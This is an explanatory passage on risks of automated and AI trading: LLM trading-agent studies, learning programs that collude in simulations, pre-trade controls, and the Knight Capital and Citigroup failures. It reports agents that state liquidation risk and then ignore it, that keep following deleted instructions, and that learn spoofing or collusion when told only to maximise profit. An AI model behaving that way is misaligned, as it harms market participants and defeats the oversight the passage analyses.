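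This is the strongest evidence in the September paper, though it applies only to contracts near the cutoff among the gainers. The leverage results have no comparable cutoff. Owners chose their own slider positions, and an owner who picks risk level 5 probably differs from one who picks level 1 in many other ways, so those results are correlations.

Before the first fleet launched, the group also replayed 3,000 saved situations to compare versions of the prompt. When the sentence "Every trade costs 2.3% in fees" was in the eighth paragraph, agents mentioned fees in 3 percent of their reasoning. After the developers moved it to the first paragraph, the figure rose to 74 percent.

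Another change reversed the effect of the slider that customers used to set how actively an agent traded. The developers had specified how often an agent at each level should observe without trading. They meant the numbers as loose guidance, but the model treated them as targets. Agents at level 5, the top setting, traded in 8.3 percent of turns, compared with 10.7 percent at level 3. The developers restored the intended order by deleting the numbers and describing the levels in comparative words. In the contest, agents at the lowest level traded in 2.8 percent of turns and those at the highest in 16.8 percent.

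Some of these repairs involved a judgement about what customers should want. At one stage, fees were the main reason for 32.5 percent of decisions not to trade. Barton and colleagues called this "fee paralysis" and reduced the share to below 10 percent by mentioning the fee next to these coins' typical daily price swings, which were much larger. Given how the median account performed, some owners might have preferred the earlier agent, which was more reluctant to trade, but they had no slider for this.

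### When a slider and a sentence disagree

If a customer sets the activity slider to 1 and then writes "trade as often as you can", the agent can't follow both instructions. The two systems resolved this kind of conflict in opposite ways.

In the first fleet, the activity slider generally affected trading more than the owners' text did. Agents at the lowest setting traded in 3.95 percent of turns if their owners had written insistent text, compared with 1.51 percent otherwise. Even with such text, they traded far less often than agents on the highest setting. In the second fleet, Barton and colleagues report, without giving figures, that strategy text routinely overrode the slider and that agents traded much more often than their setting implied. Both systems offered the same five sliders, so a customer who switched between them would have had little reason to expect the difference.

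The first fleet's prompt was not a reliable guide to which instructions the agents would follow either. It ranked urgent high-priority commands first, then medium-priority text, then the sliders, and low-priority text last. Under that ranking, the agents should have followed the text more often than they did. The order of the paragraphs may partly explain this. In pre-launch tests, the developers had placed the exception for high-priority strategies after the guidance on pace, and the pacing rule still accounted for 68.6 percent of the decisions to observe. They had to move the exception in front of the rule. The only dependable way to find out which instruction an agent will follow is to give it conflicting ones and see what it does.

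An agent may keep following an instruction after its owner deletes it. One agent in the second fleet held 31 of its 32 positions under strategy text that its owner had deleted, and it was still citing that text three weeks later. The agents in this fleet kept memory files, and Barton and colleagues count the case as an example of old memories contaminating new decisions.

### Leverage that ignored the market

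Unlike a careful trader, the second fleet didn't use less leverage when prices were highly volatile. The September study sorted 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by volatility, measured as the standard deviation of hourly price changes over the previous day.

| Group | Hourly volatility | Median leverage | Liquidated | Median return (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calmest | 0.31% | 5.0 | 0.7% | −10.6 |
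| 2 | 0.49% | 5.0 | 2.2% | −34.3 |
| 3 | 0.70% | 5.0 | 4.6% | −44.5 |
| 4 | 0.94% | 5.0 | 3.9% | −49.0 |
| 5 | 1.22% | 5.0 | 3.6% | −54.9 |
| Wildest | 1.75% | 5.0 | 4.3% | −98.2 |

The same leverage is much riskier in the table's most volatile group than in its calmest. If each hour's move is independent of the last, typical hourly moves of 0.31 percent add up to about 1.5 percent over a day, and moves of 1.75 percent add up to about 8.6 percent. At a leverage of 5, the 20 percent move that wipes out a position is about 13 times the typical daily move in the calmest group, but only a little over twice the typical daily move in the most volatile. Positions were also slightly larger in volatile markets.

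Liquidations were also concentrated among agents that followed momentum strategies, which buy whatever has been rising, and had their trading frequency set to the maximum. These agents held only about 11 percent of the positions in the sample but had 128 of the 205 liquidations. Momentum agents with a lower frequency setting held 411 positions and had no liquidations. A lower setting might have prevented the liquidations, but the owners who chose the maximum may also have written more reckless strategies.

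The developers tried to make the agents more careful by requiring each one to work out and state how far the price would have to move before the exchange liquidated its position. Agents did so in 45 percent of the turns in which they opened a position, and then chose the same sizes as before. The exchange liquidated 5.8 percent of the positions with a stated distance and 1.2 percent of the others. Barton and colleagues think that agents stated the distance mainly when they were already planning an aggressive trade. This is plausible and would mean that stating it did no harm, but it clearly didn't help either. An owner who read the reasoning would have seen the agent describe the danger correctly and then place an order that didn't take it into account, which is a reason to put limits on risk in code that the model can't override.

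The owner of one of these agents has some control over its risk because she chooses the slider settings and the text instructions. The designers also have much of the control, because they decide what the agent sees, which instruction takes precedence, and whether anything reduces leverage in a volatile market. Their control is harder for customers to notice because these decisions never appear on screen.

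### "Make a profit"

An owner can also tell an agent only to make a profit, which leaves every order parameter open. The September paper tests how stable models' choices are when they must trade. Each model faced 280 saved situations three times, without the option of staying out of the market. Claude Fable 5 changed the contract or the direction of the trade in 35 percent of the situations. The two Qwen 3.7 models that the second fleet ran on did so in roughly 90 to 95 percent. All the models' choices were about as good as chance, so the instability did no measurable harm, but an owner could not have predicted the trades even from the full prompt.

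An instruction to make a profit also doesn't specify how to make it. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Michael Wellman*, gives the example of a share that trades at $30 in one market and $32 in another. An agent that buys in the first and sells in the second makes $2 and helps bring the prices together. Wellman worries that an agent might learn to create such gaps by taking misleading actions that move a price.

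This can happen without malice. Suppose the agent learns from its profits and happens to place and cancel large sell orders in the first market. If the price there dips to 29.50 before it buys, the agent makes 2.50 dollars and becomes more likely to repeat the pattern. The extra 50 cents counts the same as the 2 dollars from the existing price gap, unless someone has written a penalty into the agent's goal or a prohibition into its code.

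Wellman and his team reproduced spoofing in laboratory models to learn what traces it leaves and how to make a market less vulnerable to it. Wellman also proposed building public programs that search for arbitrage opportunities without trading, to give early warning of what private agents might be finding. In 2016 he said nobody knew how much real manipulation was automated.

Simulations have since produced a coordinated version of what he feared. Goldstein describes a follow-up to his work with Winston Dou and Yan Ji, in which the learning programs could plan ahead. After good news about an asset, they bought together, pushed the price above what the news justified, and then gradually sold their holdings at the expense of traders who follow price trends. Nobody had told the programs to manipulate the market, and they could not exchange messages. The simulated market contained trend-followers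 to exploit, and it is unclear how many real traders would be so easy to fool for so long.

### Learning traders that hold back

The earlier study, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), has a simpler design and explains its results more fully. It puts two learning programs in a simulated market. In each period, both programs know what an asset is worth and decide how much to trade. Other traders buy and sell at random, a third group trades on price alone, and a market maker sets the price after seeing the total flow of orders.

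A simplified example shows why the two programs might benefit from restraint. Suppose an asset usually priced at 100 dollars is worth 112, and the price rises by a dollar for every 1,000 shares the programs buy.

| Program A buys | Program B buys | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 4,000 | $108 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | $106 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| 4,000 | 3,000 | $107 | $20,000 | $15,000 |

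Both do better at 3,000 shares than at 4,000, but each can gain in the short run by returning to 4,000 while the other stays at 3,000. Competition should therefore lead both to 4,000 (the first row). A cartel would keep both at 3,000 (the second row), which would hurt the traders who sell to them and anyone who relies on the price to reflect the asset's value.

The programs used Q-learning, which stores expected payoffs in a table. Each market state in the table consisted of the asset's current value and its value and price in the previous period. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each type of market, and each session continued until neither program had changed its strategy for a million periods in a row.

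In markets with little random trading, the programs captured about 75 percent of the difference between competitive and cartel profits. In the example above, that would be 17,500 dollars each. Their profits were about 10 percent above the competitive level.

Several tests suggest that the programs had learned to punish each other. When the researchers forced one program to trade aggressively for one period, it gained and the other lost. In the next period both traded aggressively and lost money, and afterwards they returned to restraint. A large enough outside price shock had the same effect, while a small one produced no reaction. In the most convincing test, the researchers removed the previous price from the programs' inputs. Neither program could then detect that the other had traded too much, and the extra profit fell to zero. The designer's choice of inputs determined whether these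 programs colluded, much as the list of nine contracts affected what the DX agents bought.

In noisy markets, the programs also traded cautiously, but they did not respond to a rival's aggressive trade. Dou and colleagues trace this caution to a flaw in how the programs learn. If a program buys heavily just as the random traders are also buying, the price jumps and it takes a large loss. It then gives the action a low value and stops trying it, so the estimate is never corrected. After a lucky result, it repeats the action, and later results correct the inflated estimate. Luck affects the results of large trades most, so the programs wrongly discard too many of them. Hiding the previous price would presumably have little effect on this caution, which doesn't depend on that price.

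### From the simulation to real markets

Some of the criticism concerns the word "collusion". Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asks how there can be a secret agreement when the Wharton paper reports no agreement, communication or intent. He is right about the ordinary meaning of the word, and it fits the noisy markets especially badly, because two programs that share a learning flaw are not conspiring. But whatever the behaviour is called, trading was less competitive and prices carried less information under both mechanisms, and a regulator who looked only for messages between traders would find none.

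The practical objections seem more serious. The sessions took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one period per second of a 6.5-hour trading day, that is about three to 8,500 years of trading, and the rules of the simulated market stayed the same throughout. Yang (2025), discussing the paper in workshop slides with the same title, asks whether anyone really trains a trading program for that long, whether there are enough observations to do it, and what happens when market conditions change.

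Dou and colleagues point out that firms already train trading programs in artificial markets before using them in real ones, which addresses the complaint about time. But their two programs adjusted to each other over millions of periods, whereas rival firms would train theirs separately. A program that had learned restraint against one opponent might then be exploited by an unfamiliar one. Collusion in the simulations also fell as the number of informed traders rose.

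These objections are about whether programs would learn the same behaviour in a real market, so Goldstein's point that programs can't tell a laboratory from a market doesn't help much. The results establish that learning programs can reach collusive profits when simply told to maximise their own profits. How often this happens in real markets is unknown.

Language-model traders such as the DX agents don't update a table of payoffs after each trade, but they can still make the same trade at about the same time without any agreement. On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of the first fleet's 3,454 active accounts bought a coin called FEET within one hour. The agents exchanged no messages, but they all ran the same model on the same template and received the same prices, and each purchase raised the trading volume that the others received on their next turn. Barton and colleagues don't identify a single cause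 and note that human speculators also crowd into whatever is attracting attention. An owner could not have learned from her own sliders or text that so many other accounts were about to make the same trade.

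## Automatic limits and stopping a system

A person supervising a trading system has to notice a problem, decide what to do, and act, while the system keeps trading. If it trades quickly enough, even a competent response comes too late, so some controls have to work automatically.

### How much builds up before a stop

The position that a faulty system accumulates before it stops is roughly

exposure = trading rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to act)

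On 1 August 2012, a faulty program left Knight Capital with about 3.5 billion dollars of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and sold about 3.15 billion dollars of shares it didn't own in 74 others, according to the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). These positions totalled 6.65 billion dollars and built up in about 45 minutes, an average of about 2.5 million dollars a second. The table applies that average pace to two hypothetical faster responses.

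| Response | Total time | Positions built up |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 45 minutes | $6.65 billion |
| An alert after 5 seconds, a decision within a minute, 5 seconds to disconnect | 70 seconds | $172 million |
| An automatic check that takes one second | 1 second | $2.5 million |

In the second row, a human team performs very well and the mistakes still total 172 million dollars. People have more time with slower systems. An algorithm that ran out of control at the average pace in Beason and Wahal's records would build up about 154,000 dollars in the same 45 minutes.

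The formula assumes a steady rate, so it understates the danger of a system that speeds up, as the sell program of May 2010 did. It also gives the size of the position rather than the loss, which for Knight was about 460 million dollars, or 7 cents per dollar of position. The SEC's order doesn't divide the 45 minutes into detecting, deciding and acting, but it records that senior staff saw a large volume of positions building at the opening, so Knight probably spent most of the time finding the cause and choosing a response.

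A firm can reduce its exposure by shortening any of the three times or by capping the rate. Automatic limits can do both.

### Price moves that end before anyone can react

Prices can also move too fast for people to react. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) argued that markets behave differently at speeds where people can no longer intervene. In their preprint, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), they counted 18,520 very fast price events in US shares between 2006 and 2011. The usual definition of such an event, from Nanex, is at least ten price moves in the same direction, totalling more than 0.8 percent, within 1.5 seconds.

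According to the preprint, an "all-machine phase" begins when crashes last less than 650 milliseconds and upward spikes less than 950. For comparison with human reactions, a chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise that a king is in check, according to Quartz's *What if someone told you the stock market crashed and spiked 18,000*.

The count is good evidence that nobody could have stepped in during these events. It is weaker evidence that interacting programs caused them, because an exchange's computer can match one large order against dozens of waiting offers within milliseconds, even if a person typed the order.

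In reply to the preprint, Golub, Keane and Poon offered a rival explanation in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), blaming US market rules and a type of order called an intermarket sweep order. An exchange normally can't fill an order at a worse price than the best one displayed elsewhere. It can do so for a sweep order because the trader simultaneously sends orders for the best quotes on the other exchanges. The rule protects only the best quote on each exchange, so the rest of the sweep order can be filled at increasingly worse prices on one exchange while better prices remain on others. On 7 October 2008, 58 trades cut the price of Goldman Sachs shares by 1.6 percent in under 400 milliseconds, and the last 57 were marked as sweep orders.

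Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 events from four very volatile months. Sweep orders started 67.85 percent of them, automatic routing between exchanges started 4.64 percent, and the other 27.51 percent fitted neither pattern. This explanation is more specific than the theory of a machine phase, but it identifies the type of order, not who or what decided to send it. A program can send sweep orders, so the two explanations conflict less than the papers suggest.

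Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, counted 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, each time in 100 heavily traded stocks. Of the 2021 events, 444 were in American Airlines stock on 28 January, during a short squeeze, in which traders who had bet against the shares rushed to buy them back. The gap between bid and ask tended to widen before an event began, and the largest jumps came with little trading. Henrichs and colleagues conclude that many events probably start when traders cancel waiting orders and leave gaps in the order book, which a market order then jumps across. They add that any trader, human or not, can cancel orders or place a market order. They did not have full order-book data and don't rule out other causes.

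The cause of these events matters to a regulator who wants fewer of them, but a firm protecting itself can take their durations as given. The events in Golub and colleagues' sample lasted 413 milliseconds on average, so a firm has to decide beforehand what its system should do during one.

### The five pre-trade controls

A pre-trade control is an automatic check that an order must pass before it reaches the market. Article 15 of the European Commission's RTS 6 requires several, and ESMA counts five main types.

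Price collars block or cancel orders whose price is too far from a reference. If XYZ is at $20, a 5 percent collar blocks an order to buy at $22. The firm must apply the collar over a period as well as to each order. Otherwise, if the collar follows the latest price and a program pays 2 percent more each time, every order passes, but the price is up 10.4 percent after five increases.

A maximum order value limits the money in one order, and a maximum order volume limits the number of shares. They catch different errors. An order for 1,000 shares looks ordinary by volume, but at $4,000 a share it costs $4 million. An order for 400,000 shares at 5 cents each costs only $20,000, but it may be for more shares than sellers in that market want to sell.

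Message limits cap how many times a system can submit, change or cancel orders. They can stop a program that places and cancels the same order thousands of times, which a limit on the value traded would miss because no trades take place.

Execution throttles count how often a strategy has run and switch the system off after a set number of repetitions. It stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A fund that expects its rebalancer to run once a day could set the throttle at three. A fourth run on the same day would disable the system, even if each order was small and fairly priced. Unlike the other four controls, which stop orders or messages, the throttle stops the system that produces them.

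Article 15 also requires limits on market and credit risk that reflect the firm's capital, and automatic blocks on orders that could breach the firm's own risk thresholds. Where appropriate, these controls apply to a client, a trader, a desk or the whole firm. Orders count towards the pre-trade limits as soon as the firm sends them. Otherwise a program could send a hundred orders before the first one traded, and each could pass because the others weren't counted yet.

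Exchanges and other venues in the UK must run their own price collars and value and volume limits under the FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, and the same standard applies in the EU. ESMA doesn't let firms rely on venue controls alone. A venue receives only the orders sent to it, so it can't add up a firm's orders on other venues.

The rules let each firm set the values of its own limits. ESMA expects firms to base these values on data, taking into account the product, its volatility and the type of strategy, and to record how often each control triggers. That record can be hard to interpret, because a limit that never triggers may mean that the firm is careful or that the limit is too loose to ever be reached.

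### Hard and soft blocks

ESMA's 2026 briefing divides pre-trade controls into hard blocks, which are mandatory, and soft blocks, which it strongly recommends. A trader can't override a hard block, even with someone else's consent. For a blocked order to go through, the firm has to review the limit itself, with its risk and compliance staff involved. A control that the trader or the trading desk can override isn't a hard block, whatever the firm calls it. A trader also may not avoid a hard block by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones.

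A soft block has a lower threshold and warns the trader and the monitoring staff before the order goes out, but the trader may continue. ESMA recommends that continuing require some effort, such as retyping the order's details, because people dismiss warnings easily. A Citigroup trader dismissed warnings in May 2022, and the resulting error was expensive. Several soft blocks in a row should prompt the monitoring staff to look for unusual activity.

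Suppose a firm sets a soft block at 100,000 dollars and a hard block at 500,000. If a trader means to buy 4,000 shares of XYZ but types 40,000, her order is for 800,000 dollars and the hard block rejects it. If she types 14,000, the order is for 280,000 dollars and triggers only a warning, so catching the mistake depends on whether she reads it.

A soft block is useful only if someone reads the warning. When a trading agent sends orders at night, the warning may reach nobody, or it may go back to the agent. ESMA doesn't discuss the second case, but the agents in Barton and colleagues' second fleet give a reason for caution, because they stated how close they were to liquidation and then chose the same position sizes as before. Hard blocks provide nearly all the protection when software trades unattended.

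A trader cannot override a hard limit, but the firm sometimes can. RTS 6 allows a firm to submit a blocked order in exceptional circumstances, for one specific trade, if the risk management function verifies it and a designated person authorises it.

### When every child order passes

Limits on single orders can miss an error in the total. ESMA therefore expects firms to apply value or volume limits to the parent order as well as to each child order, and to check the running total of the child orders against the parent.

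For example, a fund wants to buy 200,000 shares of XYZ, and its algorithm splits the order into 125 child orders of 1,600 shares each. The firm limits each child order to 5,000 shares, but two different mistakes can get past that limit.

In the first case, someone types an extra zero, so the parent order is for 2,000,000 shares instead of 200,000. The algorithm splits it into 1,250 child orders of 1,600 shares each. All of them pass the automatic checks, and the fund spends about 40 million dollars instead of 4 million. In the second case, the parent order is correct, but the algorithm fails to track how many shares it has bought, so it keeps buying after the 125th child order, which should have been the last.

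| Check | Extra zero in the parent order | Algorithm loses count |
|---|---|---|
| Child orders: at most 5,000 shares | All pass | All pass |
| Parent order: at most 500,000 shares | Blocked before the first child order | Passes |
| Running total against the parent order | Passes | Blocked at the 126th child order |

Each mistake passes two of the three checks, and a different check catches each one. ESMA says the running total is meant to prevent "possible loops of the executing algorithm", and Knight Capital had such a loop.

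### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its router, SMARS, received parent orders from the rest of the firm and sent child orders to the market. SMARS still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. While Power Peg was in use, a counter stopped it once a parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the router and didn't retest Power Peg, since nobody was using it.

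In July 2012, Knight prepared the router for the New York Stock Exchange's new program for private investors' orders. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July, a technician copied the new code in stages to the router's eight servers, but missed one. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and nobody did.

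At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began sending emails that mentioned SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight employees received 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated the old code, which had no counter, so it kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system recorded that they were complete but didn't pass this information to the router. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares.

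The unwanted shares collected in a holding account. Several sources fed this account, so staff couldn't quickly work out where the positions came from. Their main monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to memorize them. It also lagged when trading was heavy, as it was that morning.

Knight had no procedure for such an incident and left its technology team to find the fault while the router went on trading. The trouble had started with the new code, so at one point the team made a reasonable guess and removed that code from the seven servers where it worked. This made the problem worse, because those servers still held Power Peg and new orders with the flag now set it off there too.

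Knight agreed to pay 12 million dollars to settle the charges, according to the SEC (2013), and had lost nearly forty times that amount.

### Which control would have caught it

The SEC's order identifies several measures that could have prevented or limited the failure. The table lists them chronologically and adds an execution throttle, which RTS 6 now requires in the EU.

| When | Control | Likely effect |
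|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Retest Power Peg after moving its counter | Reveals that the old code can no longer stop |
| Late July 2012 | A second technician checks the installation | Finds the eighth server |
| 8:01 a.m. | Treat the emails as alerts | Gives staff 89 minutes before the opening |
| First moments of trading | Compare the router's output with its input | Stops the first surplus child order |
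| Seconds later | Link position limits to order entry | Stops orders once positions pass the limit |
| After a set number of repetitions | Execution throttle | Disables the router |
| Once staff saw the positions | A rule for when to disconnect | Ends the trading before anyone attempts a repair |

Knight's holding account already had a limit of 2 million dollars, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. At the average pace of that morning, the account would have passed 2 million in under a second. The early pace was presumably slower, with only one server at fault, but even at an eighth of the average pace, the account would have reached the limit in less than seven seconds.

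Limits on order size would probably have done nothing, because the trades averaged about 100 shares each, less than the private investor's order for XYZ. Price limits would have helped only in part. Knight had a collar at 9.5 percent from the best market price, but it didn't cover these 212 orders because they arrived before the opening. The SEC counted only 37 stocks whose price moved more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. In most of the others, the router could have kept buying and selling inside the collar even if it had covered the orders.

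Comparing output with input looks like the best of these controls. A second technician would have been cheaper, but would have caught only this cause. A router that cannot send more shares than it received stops the loop whether the cause is a missed server, a faulty counter or something nobody has thought of. Knight had a chance to learn this in October 2011, when it lost nearly 7.5 million dollars after a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. According to the SEC, it then fixed that problem but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

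### Alerts and kill functions

When a limit fails to stop a system, someone has to notice and intervene. The European Commission's RTS 6 requires real-time alerts within five seconds of the event that triggers them. Both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk function that doesn't answer to that trader must monitor the trading. ESMA adds that the head of the trading desk is not independent enough for the risk role, and that an IT department lacks the authority to challenge a trader.

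At its average pace, Knight took on 12 million dollars of positions every five seconds, so an alert cannot replace a limit. An alert is useful in the minutes that follow. It would have shown Knight's staff that a threshold had been passed, which they had to work out for themselves with their monitoring tool.

A firm must have a kill function for emergencies, which lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, including orders from its clients, at any or all of the venues it uses. To cancel only some orders, the firm needs to know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is behind each one; otherwise it can only cancel everything.

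A kill function cancels orders that are still waiting, but it doesn't reverse trades or, by itself, prevent a program from sending more orders. Knight's child orders were trading as they went out, so cancelling the waiting ones would have achieved little while the router stayed connected. RTS 6 separately requires firms to have arrangements for shutting down the algorithm or the whole trading system where appropriate, and to review and test those arrangements every year.

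### What it costs to stop

When a firm stops a trading system, it still owns whatever the system has bought. Suppose a firm buys 10 million dollars of shares and orders the sale of futures worth the same amount to hedge against a fall in the market. If the kill function cancels the futures order, the shares are unhedged, and a 2 percent fall costs the firm 200,000 dollars. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to have another way to manage open orders and positions once the algorithm is off.

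Stopping a system can also cost other traders money. If one firm's program had placed the two cheapest offers in the order book for XYZ and the firm then cancelled them, the best price would rise from $20.02 to $20.05, and the investor's order for 400 shares would cost $8,020 instead of $8,010. The extra $10 is trivial, but a large dealer might cancel its offers in thousands of shares at once. Henrichs and colleagues suspect that many very fast price events happen because cancelled orders leave gaps in the book, so an emergency stop at a big enough firm could conceivably cause one. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut down their systems "without creating disorderly trading conditions".

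A block can also trap a trader in a position she is trying to leave. Suppose her firm's hard limit is 1 million dollars per order and she holds 5 million dollars of a falling share. She can't sell it all in one order, and she isn't allowed to split the sale to get round the block. The exceptional procedure can release the order, but if the price falls another 3 percent while she waits for two signatures, the delay costs 150,000 dollars. A limit on total exposure can also trap her if it counts every order as new risk, even one that reduces her position.

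Firms can stop part of a system's trading instead of all of it. According to ESMA, a firm may respond to an alert by suspending one algorithm in one instrument, for one client or in one market, and withdraw altogether only in extreme cases. A firm could also let a halted system send orders that reduce its positions but block orders that increase them. This works for a simple holding, but less well when one position hedges another, because reducing either one can raise the total risk.

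Whether to stop first or investigate first depends on how fast the system trades. Knight lost about 10.2 million dollars for each minute its router ran. If p is the chance that an alarm is genuine, a minute spent investigating had an expected cost of p × 10.2 million dollars. Assuming an unnecessary stop would have cost 1 million dollars, stopping at once was the better choice whenever p was above about 10 percent. Nobody at Knight could have known the rate of loss during the incident, but they could see the positions growing, which was enough to suggest that p was at least that high. For a rebalancer that trades once a month, a minute's delay costs almost nothing, so its owner can investigate first.

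### What limits cannot judge

Limits can work on systems that nobody fully understands. A maximum order value blocks an oversized order whether it comes from a tired trader, a program with a missing counter or a neural network, and no one has to explain the order first. ESMA still asks firms to consider the full range of signals their AI systems might produce when setting limits, since a model can generate an order that its designers never expected.

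Automatic limits don't test the reason for an order, so an order can satisfy every limit and still be a bad idea. Sales that restored Schwab's cash target could pass every check. So could each of Coscia's orders taken alone, which is why surveillance for manipulation has to cover the pattern of orders.

Ordinary overtrading is harder still to catch with automatic limits. At the memecoin contest's fee of 2.3 percent a trade, an agent that traded its whole balance thirty times would lose half its money even if prices never moved, and no single trade would look unusual. A 20 percent limit on total losses would stop the agent after ten trades, but it would also stop a sound strategy in a bad month, because it measures only how much money has been lost.

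## Human approval and later review

In many systems, a person judges whether an order that passes every automatic limit is a good idea. At an approval gate, an agent's proposal waits until someone accepts or rejects it. In later review, the agent acts first, then a person examines the results and can change its instructions.

Approval is a real check only if the person can reach a better answer than the agent. Suppose an agent proposes to sell an investor's 400 shares of XYZ after a bad news story. She needs time to consider the proposal before the price moves. She also needs information the agent lacks, such as the tax she would owe on the sale, or to notice an error, such as the use of a story about another company with a similar name. The screen must accurately show what the order will do. She must also have the power to refuse, which she lacks if the agent sells anyway when she doesn't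 answer. If any of these is missing, her approval records her consent but gives her little protection.

### The Citigroup error

On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain, a client asked Citigroup's London trading firm to sell 24,800 futures contracts on the MSCI World, an index of shares in many countries. A trader planned to hedge part of the firm's exposure by selling a $58 million basket of European shares. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), one of the usual tools for building baskets was unavailable, so the trader entered the sale directly in the firm's order management system.

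The system accepted either a dollar value or a quantity of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the quantity field. One unit was worth $7,684.40, so the system built a basket of 349 stock orders worth about 444 billion dollars, over 7,600 times the intended amount.

The trader checked the size in only one field, which gave the quantity multiplied by the previous day's index price. The data feed for that price was down and the system had substituted −1, so the field showed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

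A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, with 18 visible at a time. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the largest UK banks and investment firms, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft blocks. The soft block for baskets over 100 million dollars was at the bottom of the list, and because of the missing data it didn't state the basket's size. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft blocks with one click, and overrode them without scrolling down. A second window gave the value of the remaining orders, about 196 billion dollars, and the trader clicked "OK".

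The first window appeared at 08:56 and the execution algorithm started at 08:56:40, so the trader spent at most about 40 seconds on both windows. To read every warning in that time, the trader would have had to read 18 lines a second.

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader's intention | | $58 million |
| Basket entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
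| Refused by the electronic trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Sent to the execution algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The volume-weighted algorithm spread its sales over the rest of the day, which helps to explain why the firm sold so little of the 189 billion. Even so, the firm sold 24 times as much as the trader had intended. An index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4 percent below its previous close within five minutes. The firm lost 48 million dollars, and the two regulators fined it a total of about 62 million pounds. 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, describes the case as the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

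### A trade shared between a person and software

The trader chose the basket, the total and the algorithm, while software valued the basket and set the size and timing of the child orders. The trader relied on the value on the screen to get the size right, and the execution algorithm worked as Citigroup expected on the total it received. The trader's approval did not legally make this manual trading, and both regulators applied their algorithmic trading rules.

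The trader approved the sale three times within a few minutes of the mistake, by executing the order, overriding the warnings and confirming the total. These checks were hardly independent, since the trader had made the mistake and still believed the wrong figure. The trader found the error at 09:07, after opening a separate system that tracked the desk's positions to check a junior colleague's booking. The system showed a short position of 800 million dollars that was growing quickly, when it should have shown a long position of 1.075 billion. Cancelling the order took several attempts and succeeded at 09:10:30.

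The people whose job was to monitor the trading did worse. The system sent 284 alerts in six seconds to a desk that was covering for absent staff. The desk did not escalate them, and checked newswires to find out why the market was falling. A second team's system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and the team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

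The second window did show 196 billion dollars, so an accurate display isn't always enough. Traders may have learned to ignore these windows. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk closed a similar pop-up that warned of a real fault, and said data problems often triggered it. The PRA also describes two internal reports from that year that found managers weren't monitoring overrides of soft blocks. Counting the overrides would have been an easy way to check whether anyone still took the warnings seriously.

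Citigroup's New York desk had a hard block on baskets worth more than 4 billion dollars, which would have stopped this order. The London desk added such a block eleven days after the error. But 4 billion dollars is 69 times the intended sale, so an order fifty times too large would pass the block, and stopping it would then depend on someone reading a warning.

### An agent that revises its own rules

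At Citigroup, software carried out a person's mistaken instruction. In *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026), a trading agent proposed changes to its own rules and a person judged them. The system, also called AllPath, began trading US shares and options in August 2026 in a paper account, which uses pretend money at real market prices. Zhang, who wrote the paper with Meng Li, was the system's only operator.

Each AllPath strategy is a file with a thesis (the reason for the position), a set of rules, an authorization level and a status. A rule might be to buy $8,000 of Nvidia shares if the price is below $205, or to sell them all if it is below $170. During market hours, ordinary code compares the rules with current prices every 15 to 60 minutes. Depending on the authorization level, a triggered rule notifies the operator, waits for approval or trades immediately within fixed limits. Each night, a language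 model reviews the day and can propose revisions to the theses and rules.

For two and a half weeks, every nightly proposal waited for the operator's approval. For the next five weeks, proposals took effect automatically if they passed the checks in code.

| | With approval | Without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Period in 2026 | 11 to 27 August | 27 August to 2 October |
| Nightly proposals | 6 | 56 |
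| Applied | 4 | 56 |
| Vetoed by the operator | 2 | None, since no approval was needed |
| Rejected by code | 0 | 0 |
| Delay | 8.8 hours (median) | About two minutes |

The agent made far more proposals in the second period. A second account, which joined the nightly reviews on 14 September, produced 24 of the 56 proposals, but the rate also rose on the original account. The market had changed too, so it isn't clear whether removing the gate contributed to the increase.

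The operator's decisions took between 11 minutes and 80.7 hours, with the longest running over a weekend. Such delays are tolerable for a change to a long-term strategy, but they caused more trouble for individual orders. The operator reviewed twelve orders and accepted eleven. The agent recorded in its memory that approval took roughly 20 to 120 minutes and that volatile prices moved in the meantime. In one case, shares that a rule was meant to sell above $1,050 each sold at $1,038.

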